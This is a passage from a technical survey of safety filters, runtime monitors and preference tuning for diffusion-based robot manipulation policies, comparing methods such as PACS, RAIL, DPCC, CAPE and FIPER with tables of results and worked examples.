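| Parallel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Mixture | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

The mixture filter succeeded in 98 of 100 runs with the shorter horizon and 99 of 100 with the longer one. None of the filters allowed a collision, so they differed only in how often the car got stuck. The parallel filter had access to every mode but still failed in every run with a wall, because its short-term reward favoured plans that ended in a stop. At the shorter horizon, the single-mode filter failed in every run even without a wall, so a blocked mode explains only some of its failures. With no wall and the longer horizon, it did slightly better than the mixture filter.

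With four modes and the longer horizon, the mixture filter took about 80 milliseconds per step, compared with 237 to 351 for the parallel filter. The car's control interval was 100 milliseconds, so only the mixture filter was fast enough on average.

Two theorems accompany the method. The first shows that the chosen trajectory's likelihood under the mixture is at least as high as any mode's weight times the likelihood of that mode's best safe trajectory under that mode. This holds only if the solver finds the global optimum, which it may not, and a likely trajectory does not necessarily reach the goal. The second theorem limits how much reward the filter can lose, but the limit is very loose because it contains a factor of about 14,000 when the discount factor is 0.99.

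The filter has not been tested with a diffusion policy. Its four modes came from four separately trained policies, one for each parking place, and a hand-written formula set their weights according to distance and heading. A diffusion policy provides only samples, so an engineer would have to draw many action chunks, group them into modes and estimate the mixture. The estimate would omit any mode that did not appear in the samples.

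Jun and Joa also do not guarantee that a safe plan at one step will be followed by another at the next. Their plans need not end in a terminal safe set, so the rest of an old plan cannot serve as a permanent fallback. They tested only stationary obstacles. Near people, the filter would need a backup such as a braking manoeuvre.

### When the policy has lost the safe route

Resampling and filtering a mixture both require the policy to have a safe mode. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether diffusion policies keep the modes in their training data. In their version of Push-T, the robot could rotate the block clockwise or anticlockwise. They paired every demonstration in a training batch with its mirror image, so the two directions were exactly balanced, and trained ten policies from different random seeds.

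On average, a policy used its preferred direction in 97.6% of its runs. Eight of the ten policies never used the other direction in 50 runs. The preferred direction varied from seed to seed, so an engineer cannot predict from the demonstrations which direction a trained policy will prefer.

If 97.6% of the gripper's samples went left, all 8 draws would be unsafe 82% of the time, compared with 1.7% in the original example. The average also doesn't show the worst cases. If a policy never goes right, drawing more samples would take time without producing a safe one.

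Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to training. They calculated an exact denoiser from the demonstrations, and with the same sampler it produced both directions about equally often. From 256 noise samples, it generated chunks close to 174 different demonstrated ones. Given the same noise, the trained networks generated chunks close to only 2.6 different demonstrated ones on average.

Their explanation starts with the random pairing of noise and actions during training. As in the bottle example, the network has to shift from predicting an average at high noise to predicting each mode separately as the noise falls. If it learns this transition too weakly, a small imbalance from training can push nearly every sample to the same side. Robot actions have fewer dimensions than images, so the modes overlap over a wide range of noise levels.

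To check this, they shifted the noisy input from one mode toward the other and measured how much the predicted clean action changed. At the noise level where the modes begin to separate, the trained networks' predictions changed 5.6% as much as the exact denoiser's.

Mode collapse is also a problem for CS-Pi. If a perfect network had learned to send 2.4% of samples right, about 65% of samples would still go right after adding noise around +0.10 m as before. But a collapsed network barely responds to the position of the noisy sample, so it would probably send most samples left.

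The remedy, Immiscible Diffusion Policy, changes only how training pairs noise with actions. For each batch, a matching algorithm assigns noise samples to action chunks to minimize the total distance between them. Similar chunks then tend to get noise from the same region, which helps the network distinguish the modes. The method needs no mode labels and does not change how the policy generates actions. Training begins with random pairing and switches to matching when the policy performs reasonably well but still produces every mode.

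On Push-T, the less common direction rose from 2.4% to 35% of runs with no loss of performance. If the safe route had that share, all 8 draws would miss it about 3% of the time. In two other simulated tasks with two modes, the less common mode's share rose from 3% to 20% and from 4% to 33%. A real humanoid had used only one arm for each of two tasks, but with the retrained policies it used both arms equally often.

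A recovered mode may be less reliable, however. In a task where the robot rotated a sign with a QR code, the policy recovered a fourth way to rotate it, but this succeeded in only 40% of attempts, probably two out of five. Overall success on that task fell from 87% to 73%. On the humanoid, success fell from 75% to 60% in one task and from 100% to 90% in the other. An engineer should test each mode separately before relying on it, since a route that avoids the arm may be no safer if the robot drops the object.

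### Finding routes that nobody demonstrated

Sometimes none of the demonstrated routes is safe. *CAPE* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) widens the set of available paths while the robot is moving. Its policy learned from 1,000 paths through empty scenes and generates a complete path of 32 waypoints. After the robot executes two waypoints, the program adds a little noise to the rest of the path, then denoises it with a collision cost that pushes it away from obstacles. The program repeats this cycle until the robot reaches its goal. Repeated small corrections can move the path into areas where the original policy would rarely go.

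In simulated scenes with moderate clutter and only a wrist camera, CAPE completed 76% of runs without a collision. A version that started each new path from pure noise completed 50%, and a single plan with no updates completed 36%. On a real robot picking up a roll of tape in heavy clutter, CAPE succeeded in four of five trials, the version that started from noise succeeded in one, and the single plan succeeded in none.

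CAPE mostly adjusts the path the robot is already following. It worked best with noise at level 2 out of 25, and its advantage had disappeared by level 10. So little noise probably would not move a gripper from one side of a bottle to the other. CS-Pi adds more noise when a chunk is far from safe, so it has a better chance of moving the gripper to the other side. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may be better if the first path is poor, but they do not say how to detect a poor path.

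Like other forms of guidance, CAPE does not enforce a hard constraint, and 24% of the runs with the wrist camera still ended in a collision. Its collision cost also covers only the end of the arm.

### How penalties and budgets affect the modes

Training for reward can remove modes that a filter might later need. Under the reweighting formula, two safe routes with equal rewards keep their relative shares. If β = 1 and one route earns 0.5 more because it is slightly faster, one round of training multiplies its odds over the other by 1.65. When each round starts from the latest policy, ten rounds multiply those odds by 148, which can nearly eliminate the slower route even though it is safe.

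In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning can reduce the number of routes a policy can use. Their simulated task had 24 routes past a set of obstacles. Before fine-tuning, the policy could complete 20 of them with at least 80% success. Four standard fine-tuning methods raised overall success from 94% to between 98% and 100%, but left only one to six usable routes on average, probably because shorter routes earned more reward.

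Their remedy adds a reward for keeping behaviours distinct. A second network sets the policy's starting noise according to a code z, and a classifier predicts z from the states the robot visits. The extra reward is proportional to log q(z | x) − log p(z), where q is the classifier's estimate and p(z) is the original probability of the code. It is high when different codes lead to recognizably different movements. With this reward, the policies kept between seven and ten of the 24 routes, which is more than without it but still a large loss.

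Reward training does not always make a policy lose modes. Liu and colleagues, who improve a flow-matching policy through small Gaussian corrections, placed a simulated agent midway between several equally good goals. The trained policy kept several directions of movement, while a Gaussian policy averaged them and hardly moved. Longhini and colleagues also found that all the methods they tested kept both modes of a simple robot reaching task.

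A safety penalty can cause a similar loss if the hazard was always in the same place during training. Suppose an engineer trains the gripper policy with the person's arm on the left until only 5% of samples go that way. If the arm later blocks the right, and the policy does not respond to its position, 95% of samples are unsafe and all 8 draws fail 66% of the time. Stronger avoidance in training leaves the filter even fewer safe samples. With a fixed penalty of λ = 6, only 0.37% of samples go left, so all 8 draws fail 97% of the time.

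To avoid this, the engineer can train the policy with the arm sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other, and include the arm's position in the observations, so that the policy learns a different distribution for each case. For hazards nobody anticipated, it may be better to keep all the demonstrated routes and let the filter reject the unsafe ones.

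## Keeping the policy in familiar states after a safety correction

When a filter changes an action, it also changes the robot's next observation. Suppose a filter has pushed the gripper to +0.10 m, just clear of the person's arm. The cameras now show the bottle from a position that no operator used, and the policy must generate its next chunk from those images. If that chunk is slightly wrong, the robot ends up somewhere even less familiar, and the errors compound.

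Researchers call a mismatch between training and use a distribution shift. It can have three causes, and they affect the safety methods differently:

- The world has changed. The bottle is taller than those in the demonstrations, for example, and the policy misjudges its motion.
- The rule has changed. A person's arm is on the table for the first time, so a motion that used to be fine is now forbidden.
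- A safety correction has moved the robot. The objects and the rule may both be familiar, but the robot is somewhere the demonstrations never went.

| Cause | Policy trained with a penalty | Policy trained under a budget, with a learned cost critic | Filter with a robot model and perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed world | learned avoidance may not carry over | the budget covers only training situations, and the critic may misjudge new ones | still checks every action, but a wrong model or a missed object voids the guarantee |
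| New rule | needs retraining | the critic still estimates the old cost | the engineer changes h, if the sensors can measure what it needs |
| Safety correction | arises only if someone adds a filter, and the task may then fail | the same, and the critic may be wrong in the new states | the robot stays safe while the assumptions hold, but may not finish the task |

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intervention-Robust VLA* that safety training provides no hard constraint when a robot meets conditions outside its training scenarios. Learned critics are unreliable in unfamiliar states, so *FAITH* (2026), which trains a critic and a filter together, lets a backup policy take over in some training runs. The critic then trains on the states a backup would reach. *FAITH* also keeps old examples of unsafe and nearly unsafe behaviour, because the policy stops producing them as it improves.

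A filter is vulnerable to errors in its inputs. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) tests filters with obstacles that move for 1.5 seconds and then stop. The version of AEGIS (the CBF layer for vision-language-action models) it uses for comparison locates the obstacle only once, at the start, so after the obstacle moves, the filter still enforces its constraint around the original, now empty position.

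### Slowing down without leaving the path

Römer and colleagues, whose unfiltered robots broke the safety rule in every run beside a person, argue that a filter should change the robot's speed and leave its path alone. A hand that blocks the way usually moves on, so the robot can wait and then continue along a path the policy knows. Their path-consistent safety filter, PACS, works as follows:

1. The policy generates a chunk of small changes in joint angle. The program adds these to the current joint angles to get a list of waypoints.
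2. It computes the fastest trajectory through all the waypoints that respects limits on each joint's position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).
3. Up to 1,000 times per second, it takes the next short stretch of this trajectory and attaches a stopping motion along the same path.
4. It computes all the space the robot could occupy during this combined motion, and all the space the person could occupy in the same time. If the two never overlap, or the robot's energy is low enough whenever they do, the robot executes the stretch. Otherwise it follows the stopping motion that passed the previous check.

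The fourth step, the reachability check, allows for trajectory-tracking errors, measurement errors, sensor delay, and a person moving in any direction within assumed limits on speed and acceleration. The safety proof works by induction, because the robot starts at rest in a safe state and begins each new stretch only with a verified way to stop at the end of it.

Older path-consistent filters accept only a single goal position, where the robot stops. Given an action chunk, they would make the robot either stop at every waypoint or skip some and lose the detail of the motion. PACS avoids this by planning through the whole chunk at once.

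Slowing down can itself put the policy in an unfamiliar state. If the policy's observations include joint speeds, an arm standing still halfway to a block doesn't resemble anything in the demonstrations. Römer and colleagues therefore gave their real-robot policies only camera images and joint angles. Their simulated policies received the positions from the last two time steps, which indirectly reveal speed, but braking did not noticeably hurt those policies either.

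The simulated tests added a moving ball to three standard manipulation tasks, with 100 runs per task. "No contact" means the robot had to stand still whenever contact was possible, and "energy limit" means it could make gentle contact.

| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS trajectory, safety intervention off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
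| CBF filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Braking with single actions, no contact | 97% | 26% | 0% | 41% |
| Braking with single actions, energy limit | 94% | 33% | 4% | 44% |
| PACS, no contact | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, energy limit | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

Braking barely reduced performance compared with the same system without safety interventions, but that system already performed 21 percentage points worse than the original controller. Römer and colleagues attribute this gap mostly to small errors in converting the policy's hand movements into joint angles. Comparing results with PACS on and off doesn't reveal this loss, so an engineer whose policy outputs hand movements should measure it separately.

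The real-robot policies already output joint angles. Each row below covers 30 runs with the filter and 30 without it. SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action model that uses flow matching.

| Task and policy | Success without filter | Time in an unsafe state without filter | Success with PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks, diffusion policy | 77% | 67% | 80% |
| Taking a block from a hand, diffusion policy | 100% | 32% | 97% |
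| Taking a block from a hand, SmolVLA | 77% | 41% | 80% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 85% | 63% |

None of the 120 runs with PACS contained a violation. If the runs were independent, this result is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 2.5% per run. The rule assumes limits on the person's movement, so the lack of violations does not show whether those limits are right. In the feeding task, a real person took part only in a demonstration outside the measured runs.

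On the sorting task, Römer and colleagues also tested the policy with a CBF filter, and it succeeded in 43% of runs. Plots of the hand's path show that the CBF filter often pushed the robot out of the area that the demonstrations covered, and the policy had trouble returning. PACS did better because it slowed the robot inside that area.

### Obstacles that stay where they are

Römer and colleagues tested one CBF design, so their results do not show that CBF filters in general ruin diffusion policies. The 11% success rate on the easiest task, lifting a cube, may partly reflect that design or its settings. AEGIS, with a different CBF and stationary obstacles, raised average task success.

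The moving obstacles also favoured braking, because waiting works if the obstacle leaves. If the person's arm stays beside the bottle, PACS stops the gripper in front of it, where the gripper stays unless a later chunk takes it around the other side. Römer and colleagues say they designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work.

*VLSA* describes robots that cleared an obstacle but ended up higher above the table than in most demonstrations. The policy then behaved erratically and did not return to its goal. According to *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026), a barrier layer can block a motion but cannot supply a better one, so the problem gets worse when a task needs several interventions.

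Huang and colleagues tested whether better demonstrations solve this problem. A Franka arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and in every run an obstacle blocked the direct path. Braking alone could never have completed either task. They used the AEGIS filter with two models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, and trained every version on 200 demonstrations per task. Fifty of these were ordinary, and the other 150 were of one of three types:

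- ordinary demonstrations, which took the direct path;
- varied demonstrations, which curved or shifted to the left or right although nothing was in the way;
- avoidance demonstrations, which passed above, left or right of an obstacle.

The table shows how often the robot completed the task without a collision, in 20 runs per entry.

| Demonstrations and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
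|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision in all these settings, so the demonstrations affected only whether the robot finished the task. Varied demonstrations worked nearly as well as avoidance demonstrations, and engineers can record the varied ones without knowing what the obstacles will be. With only 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 had a safe success rate of 50% or 60% on the sponge task, depending on which of the two types was added, compared with 5% for ordinary demonstrations.

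A short proof supports the idea. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in the ordinary demonstrations, p_v the distribution in the varied ones, and p_S the distribution that the robot visits with the filter running. If a share b of the data is varied, the distance from the whole dataset to p_S is at most

(1 − b) × distance(p₀, p_S) + b × distance(p_v, p_S)

With b = 0.75 and distances of 0.9 and 0.5, the combined distance is at most 0.6. But the proof assumes what it should establish, that the varied demonstrations are closer to p_S, and nobody measured these distances. The proof also holds p_S fixed, although a retrained policy moves differently and triggers the filter in different places.

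Varied demonstrations do not replace the filter. Without it, the π0.5 policy trained on varied demonstrations avoided collisions in 80% of sponge runs, and the one trained on avoidance demonstrations did so in 65%. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

A policy can also learn about corrected states by practising with the filter on, as *FAITH* does. Its training reward contains no safety term, and the policy adapts to whatever the filter lets through. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, go further and pass the training gradient through the filter. For the simple velocity filter described earlier, the executed command changes with the policy's command according to the matrix

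I − n nᵀ

whenever the filter acts, where n is the unit vector pointing away from the obstacle and I is the identity matrix. The matrix removes the part of a change that points toward or away from the obstacle, because the filter overrides it. If training uses I alone, it credits the policy for changes that never reach the robot. SAFTER uses a more elaborate filter with a backup manoeuvre, but the effect is the same in kind. In its strongly shifted test environment, replacing the correct matrix with the identity cut success from 61.4% to 6.2%.

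*FAITH* and SAFTER use conventional reinforcement learning, not diffusion policies. A policy trained this way may also come to depend on its filter, as the CBF-RL policies did when they were trained with the filter on but without a penalty.

### Checking a chunk and its backup plan

Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, built a filter that keeps the policy's own actions whenever it can. While the robot executes part of one chunk of actions, the filter predicts where that part will end and gets the next chunk from the policy. It accepts the next part only if the whole arm stays clear of obstacles throughout the motion and a safe stopping plan exists from the point where the motion ends. Otherwise, the robot follows the stopping plan it already has.

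To cover the time between waypoints, the program bounds how far each joint could turn. Over a short interval δ, a joint with speed q̇ and maximum acceleration a turns by at most

|q̇| δ + ½ a δ²

A joint that starts at 1 rad/s and has a maximum acceleration of 10 rad/s² can turn up to 0.15 rad in 0.1 s, which moves a point 0.8 m from the joint by up to 12 cm. In 0.01 s, it can turn up to 0.0105 rad, which moves the same point by about 0.8 cm. The program therefore divides the motion into many short intervals and checks the space that the arm could sweep through in each.

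Jung and colleagues take the maximum acceleration from the demonstrations and add a small margin. In an unfamiliar state, a policy might command a sharper movement than any operator made, and the collision check would then cover too little space. A limit that the motor controller enforces would be safer.

In simulation, an arm had to pick up a can from clutter and put it in a bin. The table gives averages over five training seeds, with 50 runs per seed. ACT is an imitation-learning policy that also generates action chunks.

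| Policy | Success | Success without a violation | Average length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 723 steps |
| Diffusion policy with RAIL | 68% | 68% | 1,385 steps |
| ACT | 74% | 62% | 1,435 steps |
| ACT with RAIL | 58% | 58% | 1,294 steps |

RAIL eliminated collisions but lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points for the diffusion policy and 16 for ACT. Part of this drop occurred because the unfiltered policies had completed some runs by pushing the clutter aside. Counting only safe successes, RAIL raised the diffusion policy's success rate by 10 points and lowered ACT's by 4. The diffusion policy also took almost twice as long with RAIL, which suggests that the policy and the filter often conflicted.

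RAIL's effect seems to depend on how much of each chunk the robot executes. Across eight versions of the diffusion policy, RAIL raised safe success by an average of 9.25 points when the robot executed 8 actions at a time and 2.25 points when it executed 16. For ACT, the average changes were +2 and −7.2 points, respectively. Executing fewer actions at a time gives the policy more chances to propose an acceptable plan. In one run, the diffusion policy proposed several unsafe plans in a tight gap before it happened to sample one that passed.

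RAIL also worked when the training data violated the safety rule. In two simulated mazes, the diffusion policy always reached the goal, but it did so safely in only 15% of runs because its training data included collisions with the walls. With RAIL, it reached the goal safely in 97% and 95% of runs. The backup planner alone did so in 58% and 49%, so what the policy had learned about the route still helped.

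RAIL assumes that obstacles stay still, and each plan took about 0.42 s on the real arm. RAIL also has to predict the policy's next observation, which is manageable when the observation is a list of positions, as in these tests, but much harder with camera images.

### Leaving room for errors in the robot model

If the robot model is imperfect, a plan that barely satisfies a new constraint may violate it when the robot moves. The standard remedy is constraint tightening, in which the planner obeys a stricter constraint than the real one. *Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints* (DPCC; Römer, von Rohr and Schoellig, 2024) combines tightening with projection during denoising.

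Let the true next state be f(x, a) + w, where f is the model and w is an unknown error no larger than γ. DPCC shrinks the safe set by γ on all sides and requires the planned states to lie in the smaller set. If the planned next state is at least γ inside the original boundary, the error cannot move the true next state outside the safe set. For the gripper, with γ = 0.025 m, the planned offset must be at least +0.125 m to guarantee a real offset of at least +0.10 m.

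This argument covers one step, and DPCC executes only the first action before it measures the state and plans again. A robot that executes 8 actions from a chunk without measuring the state again needs a larger margin. If each step can add an error of 0.025 m, the total error after 8 steps can reach 0.20 m, and the last planned offset would have to be at least +0.30 m.

At each time step, DPCC generates four short trajectories. After every denoising step, it projects them onto the set of trajectories that satisfy the tightened constraints and follow the dynamics model. It then picks either the trajectory that these projections changed least or the one closest to the previous plan. Both choices keep the robot near states covered by the policy's training data.

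In simulation, a robot hand had to pass six obstacles and stay out of additional forbidden areas. Depending on the layout, only 4% to 10% of the demonstrations satisfied the new constraints. The table shows how often each method reached the goal without a violation. The version of DPCC shown picks the trajectory it changed least.

| Method | Without tightening | With tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance by a cost gradient | 9% | 13% |
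| Projection without a robot model | 7% | 7% |
| One projection at the end, with a robot model | 32% | 96% |
| DPCC | 49% | 98% |

Tightening the constraints made the largest difference, but it helped only methods whose plans the robot could follow. A single projection at the end did almost as well as DPCC, whose repeated projections mainly shortened the runs from 79 time steps to 69.

The theorem guarantees safety in every run if γ is correct and the projection problem has a solution at every step. DPCC still violated the constraints occasionally, and 2% of its runs did not both reach the goal and satisfy the constraints. Römer and colleagues estimated γ from 100 runs without the new constraints, so the estimate may not hold where the constraints send the robot. They also do not prove that the projection problem will still have a solution at the next step.

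In a further test, the model used a wrong time step. DPCC still succeeded safely in 99% of runs when the time step was half the true value and in 95% when it was double. The rate fell to 86% at a quarter of the true value and 77% at four times the true value. A rough model is much better than none, though such errors can exceed the γ that the guarantee assumes. All these tests used stationary constraints. Computing each action took about 80 milliseconds.

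### Noticing that the policy is lost

The methods so far prevent unsafe motion or make it easier for the policy to continue after a correction. A runtime monitor instead checks for signs that the policy is likely to fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor that combines two measurements and needs only examples of successful runs.

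FIPER uses two small networks to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. Both receive the policy's internal representation of the camera images and joint positions. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's output on observations from successful runs. Their outputs are close on familiar observations and usually differ on unfamiliar ones, so FIPER uses the distance between them as a novelty score.

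FIPER measures a policy's uncertainty about what to do by drawing many action chunks for the same observation and estimating their entropy, which is low when the samples concentrate in a few narrow ranges. Variance would be misleading here, because the offsets for the gripper's two routes have an overall standard deviation of 0.295 m, the same as those of an uncertain policy that spreads its offsets in one wide Gaussian. But the entropy of the two-route policy is about 1.6 nats lower, because almost all its samples lie close to one route or the other.

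FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent chunks and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. An unfamiliar observation alone does not trigger an alarm, because the policy may handle it well. Calibration used 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real one.

The tests covered sorting, stacking, Push-T, folding a rope and pushing a chair, with changes such as new block sizes or a twisted rope. The table compares ways to combine the two scores and set the thresholds.

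| Alarm rule | Failed runs detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% |
| Both scores, conformal band | 72% | 16% |
| Either score, constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% |

The sensitive version of FIPER had a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm) of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for STAC, an older monitor, and 0.69 for logpZO, which uses only observations. FIPER also raised its correct alarms earlier, after 30% of the maximum run length on average, compared with 42% for STAC and 35% for logpZO.

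Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, combines STAC with a vision-language model in a monitor called Sentinel. STAC compares the overlapping parts of two successive chunk distributions and treats large disagreements as a sign of erratic behaviour. The vision-language model checks whether the task is progressing, since a policy can act consistently without making progress. Römer, Kobras and colleagues found that STAC also tends to react when a policy that is working properly is choosing between two routes.

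A false-alarm rate of 35% is hard to tolerate if failures are rare. If 5% of runs fail, the sensitive version detects about 46 of the 50 failures in 1,000 runs but also interrupts about 330 of the 950 successes, so only about one alarm in eight is real. FIPER has a proven limit on false alarms, but the proof covers only successful runs in familiar conditions and does not apply to the sensitive threshold. It also does not limit how many failures the monitor misses.

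For a hard constraint, FIPER's most important limitation is that it predicts whether the task will fail, not whether someone will get hurt. In the gripper example, the policy does not respond to the person's arm and keeps choosing between its two usual routes. The novelty score may rise when the arm appears, but the entropy does not, so the alarm does not go off even though six chunks in ten head for the arm. A monitor can trigger extra caution, but the filter still has to check every action.

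### What happens after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the robot already has a safe fallback, because none may exist if the program starts looking after the alarm. RAIL and PACS both verify a stopping motion before they let the robot take the step that might require it.

The fallback also must not depend on whatever caused the alarm. If the camera view is unfamiliar, the obstacle detector may be wrong too, and a fallback that steers around obstacles would rely on the same wrong detections. Retracing the last part of the path in joint angles doesn't require the detector, but it is safe only if nobody has moved into the space behind the arm. Stopping on the current path needs the least information, and PACS verifies the stop against every position a person could reach, provided its measurement errors stay within the assumed bounds.

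Standing still also has to be safe. It usually is for an arm above a table, but a gripper that has trapped someone's hand keeps pressing if it holds its position, and a humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall. For those robots, the fallback has to release the grip or finish the step, and the engineer has to verify that motion just as carefully.

FIPER updates its alarm scores only when the policy generates a chunk, so it cannot react to anything that happens while the robot is executing one.

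After a stop, the robot needs a way back to the task. If the policy restarts from the same position, it receives the same unfamiliar observation and may raise the same alarm. It can draw new chunks in case one passes the filter, as in RAIL's tight gap, but an engineer should limit the number of attempts. If they all fail, the robot can retreat along a verified path to a position that the demonstrations covered, or ask a person for help. If the person then demonstrates how to finish from where the robot stopped, the recording covers the kind of state that the training data lacked.

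## When people's preferences pull against the constraint

Demonstrations teach a robot how to do a task, but the people around it may want the task done differently, for example faster or more smoothly. Most people find it hard to express these preferences as a formula but easy to say which of two video clips they like better. A preference reward is a reward function that a network learns from these choices. Training a policy on this reward can make the robot more pleasant to work with, but can also push the policy toward states that the safety constraint forbids.

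### From choices to a policy

The standard description of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(A) is the total reward of clip A, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / ( exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) )

A network assigns a reward to every time step, the program adds up the rewards in each clip, and training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If raters choose clip A over clip B 88% of the time, the fitted difference in total reward is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

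The probabilities in this formula depend only on differences in reward. Adding 100 to every clip's reward leaves them unchanged, so the learned reward has no level that separates acceptable clips from unacceptable ones. A rater who has to choose between two collisions still picks one, even though both are unacceptable.

An engineer can train the policy on the learned reward with the same methods that work for penalties. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward network by solving the reweighting formula for the reward. If π is the best policy for some reward, that reward equals β log(π/p) plus a constant, where p is the original policy. DPO can therefore train π directly by raising log(π/p) for the preferred action relative to the other one.

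Instead of the probability of a diffusion policy's finished chunk, which is hard to compute, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, use that of the whole denoising sequence, because each step draws from a Gaussian with a known formula. For one step, let

ρ_k(A) = log( π(Aᵏ⁻¹ | Aᵏ) / p(Aᵏ⁻¹ | Aᵏ) )

If A_w is the preferred chunk and A_l the other one, the loss is

L = −log S( β Σ_k [ ρ_k(A_w) − ρ_k(A_l) ] ), where S(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

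Raters usually judge whole runs, so the program pairs the two runs moment by moment and assumes every action in the preferred run is better than its counterpart. This is a safety risk because if raters prefer a run in which the gripper brushes past someone's hand for half a second, training reinforces that movement too.

Ordinary DPO also tries to satisfy every label, including mistakes. RoDiF lets the policy disregard up to a chosen fraction of the labels. Vatsa and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks that the pretrained policies could do in several ways, one of which counted as preferred. They made the labels without raters, by pairing recorded runs of the preferred kind with runs of other kinds, and in some tests they reversed a share of the labels. The table shows how often the robot acted in the preferred way.

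| Task | Preferred way | Before tuning | After, correct labels | After, 30% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | pass the obstacles on the left | 20% | 88% | 84% |
| Pushing | red block to red target | 20% | 68% | 66% |
| Sorting | red block before blue | 23% | 38% | 33% |
| Aligning | push the box from inside | 82% | 90% | 86% |
| Stacking | red, then blue, then green | 26% | 52% | 41% |

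Task success changed less, rising from 78% to 88% on Avoid and falling from 58% to 53% on Pushing. After tuning on Avoid, the share of runs that passed on the left was also 88%, so probably every successful run went left. If something then blocks the left side, a filter has almost no other route to choose from. Preferences can also shift a policy with very little data. On Pushing, ten pairs of runs brought the preferred share to 76%.

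Preference tuning also works on real robots. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) trained a pair of robot arms to fold clothes in a particular style, using 60 demonstrations of the wanted style and 60 of an unwanted one. Across nine combinations of garment and style, their best method averaged 0.69 of the full score, compared with 0.56 for ordinary training on the wanted demonstrations. The choice of preference method matters, since standard DPO averaged 0.55.

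### Why raters may like an unsafe motion

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) point out in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* that people may prefer some unsafe clips and dislike some safe ones. One likely reason is that many safety rules concern what could have happened, which a clip does not show. The arm in the braking example must stay at least 1.31 m from a walking person at full speed and 0.67 m at half speed, so at 1 m it follows the rule at half speed but not at full speed. If the person stands still in both clips, the rater sees a brisk robot and a sluggish one, and has no visible reason to choose the sluggish one. A close pass can also appeal to raters, because the shortest path looks the most skilful as long as nobody moves.

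Even raters who notice the danger may judge by different criteria. Suppose they compare a left pass with a right pass in the gripper example, with the person's arm on the left. Three quarters of them judge how the motion looks and choose left 88% of the time. The rest judge safety and always choose right. Left then wins 66% of the comparisons, and the learned reward gives it a bonus of 0.67. Because a single preference label combines both criteria, the safety raters' objections only reduce the bonus. With β = 1 and no other safety measure, the tuned policy passes on the left 74% of the time.

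A method that tolerates wrong labels, such as RoDiF, could make this worse because it can't distinguish a minority that objects on safety grounds from one that clicked the wrong button.

### The gripper with a preference bonus

Now suppose that all the raters judge by taste, so the blocked left side gets the full bonus of 2. With β = 1, the unsafe share is

0.6 e^(2−λ) / ( 0.6 e^(2−λ) + 0.4 )

| Safety method | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
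|---|---|---|
| None: unsafe choices | 60% | 92% |
| Fixed penalty of λ = 3: unsafe choices | 6.9% | 36% |
| Budget of 0.05: unsafe choices | 5% | 5% |
| Budget of 0.05: λ needed | 3.35 | 5.35 |
| Filter: unsafe choices that the robot executes | 0% | 0% |
| Filter: decisions in which it has to intervene | 60% | 92% |

The fixed penalty fails without any visible change to the safety settings. Getting the violation rate back to 6.9% takes λ = 5. The bonus also depends on how consistent the raters are. If 99% of them chose left, the bonus would be 4.6 and λ = 3 would leave 88% of choices unsafe. An engineer who adds preference data therefore has to measure the violation rate again, even if λ and the cost function haven't changed.

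The policy stays within the budget because λ rises with the bonus. An algorithm that caps λ at 10, as RADPO does, could no longer keep the policy within this budget once the bonus exceeded 6.65.

The multiplier λ measures how much the best achievable objective would improve for each extra unit of permitted violations. With the bonus, relaxing the budget from 0.05 to 0.06 improves the objective by about 0.05, compared with 0.03 without it. The bonus raises λ by exactly 2, from 3.35 to 5.35, because each avoided violation now also means giving up a bonus of 2. λ reflects the constraint's effect on reward and on distance from the original policy, not how badly a collision would hurt a person. A jump in λ after new preference data arrive is still useful to a reviewer, because it suggests that violations have started to earn reward.

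The filter blocks every unsafe choice as long as its safety function is right, but the robot becomes much less useful. If the program draws 8 chunks and looks for a safe one to keep, all 8 are now unsafe 50% of the time, up from 1.7%. The robot would have to brake in half of its decisions instead of making the quick pass on the left that people asked for.

### Putting safety strictly first

If a constraint has a finite price, a large enough bonus can buy a violation. Strict priority rules this out by using preference only to choose among safe actions:

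π*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z if h(y) ≥ 0, and zero otherwise

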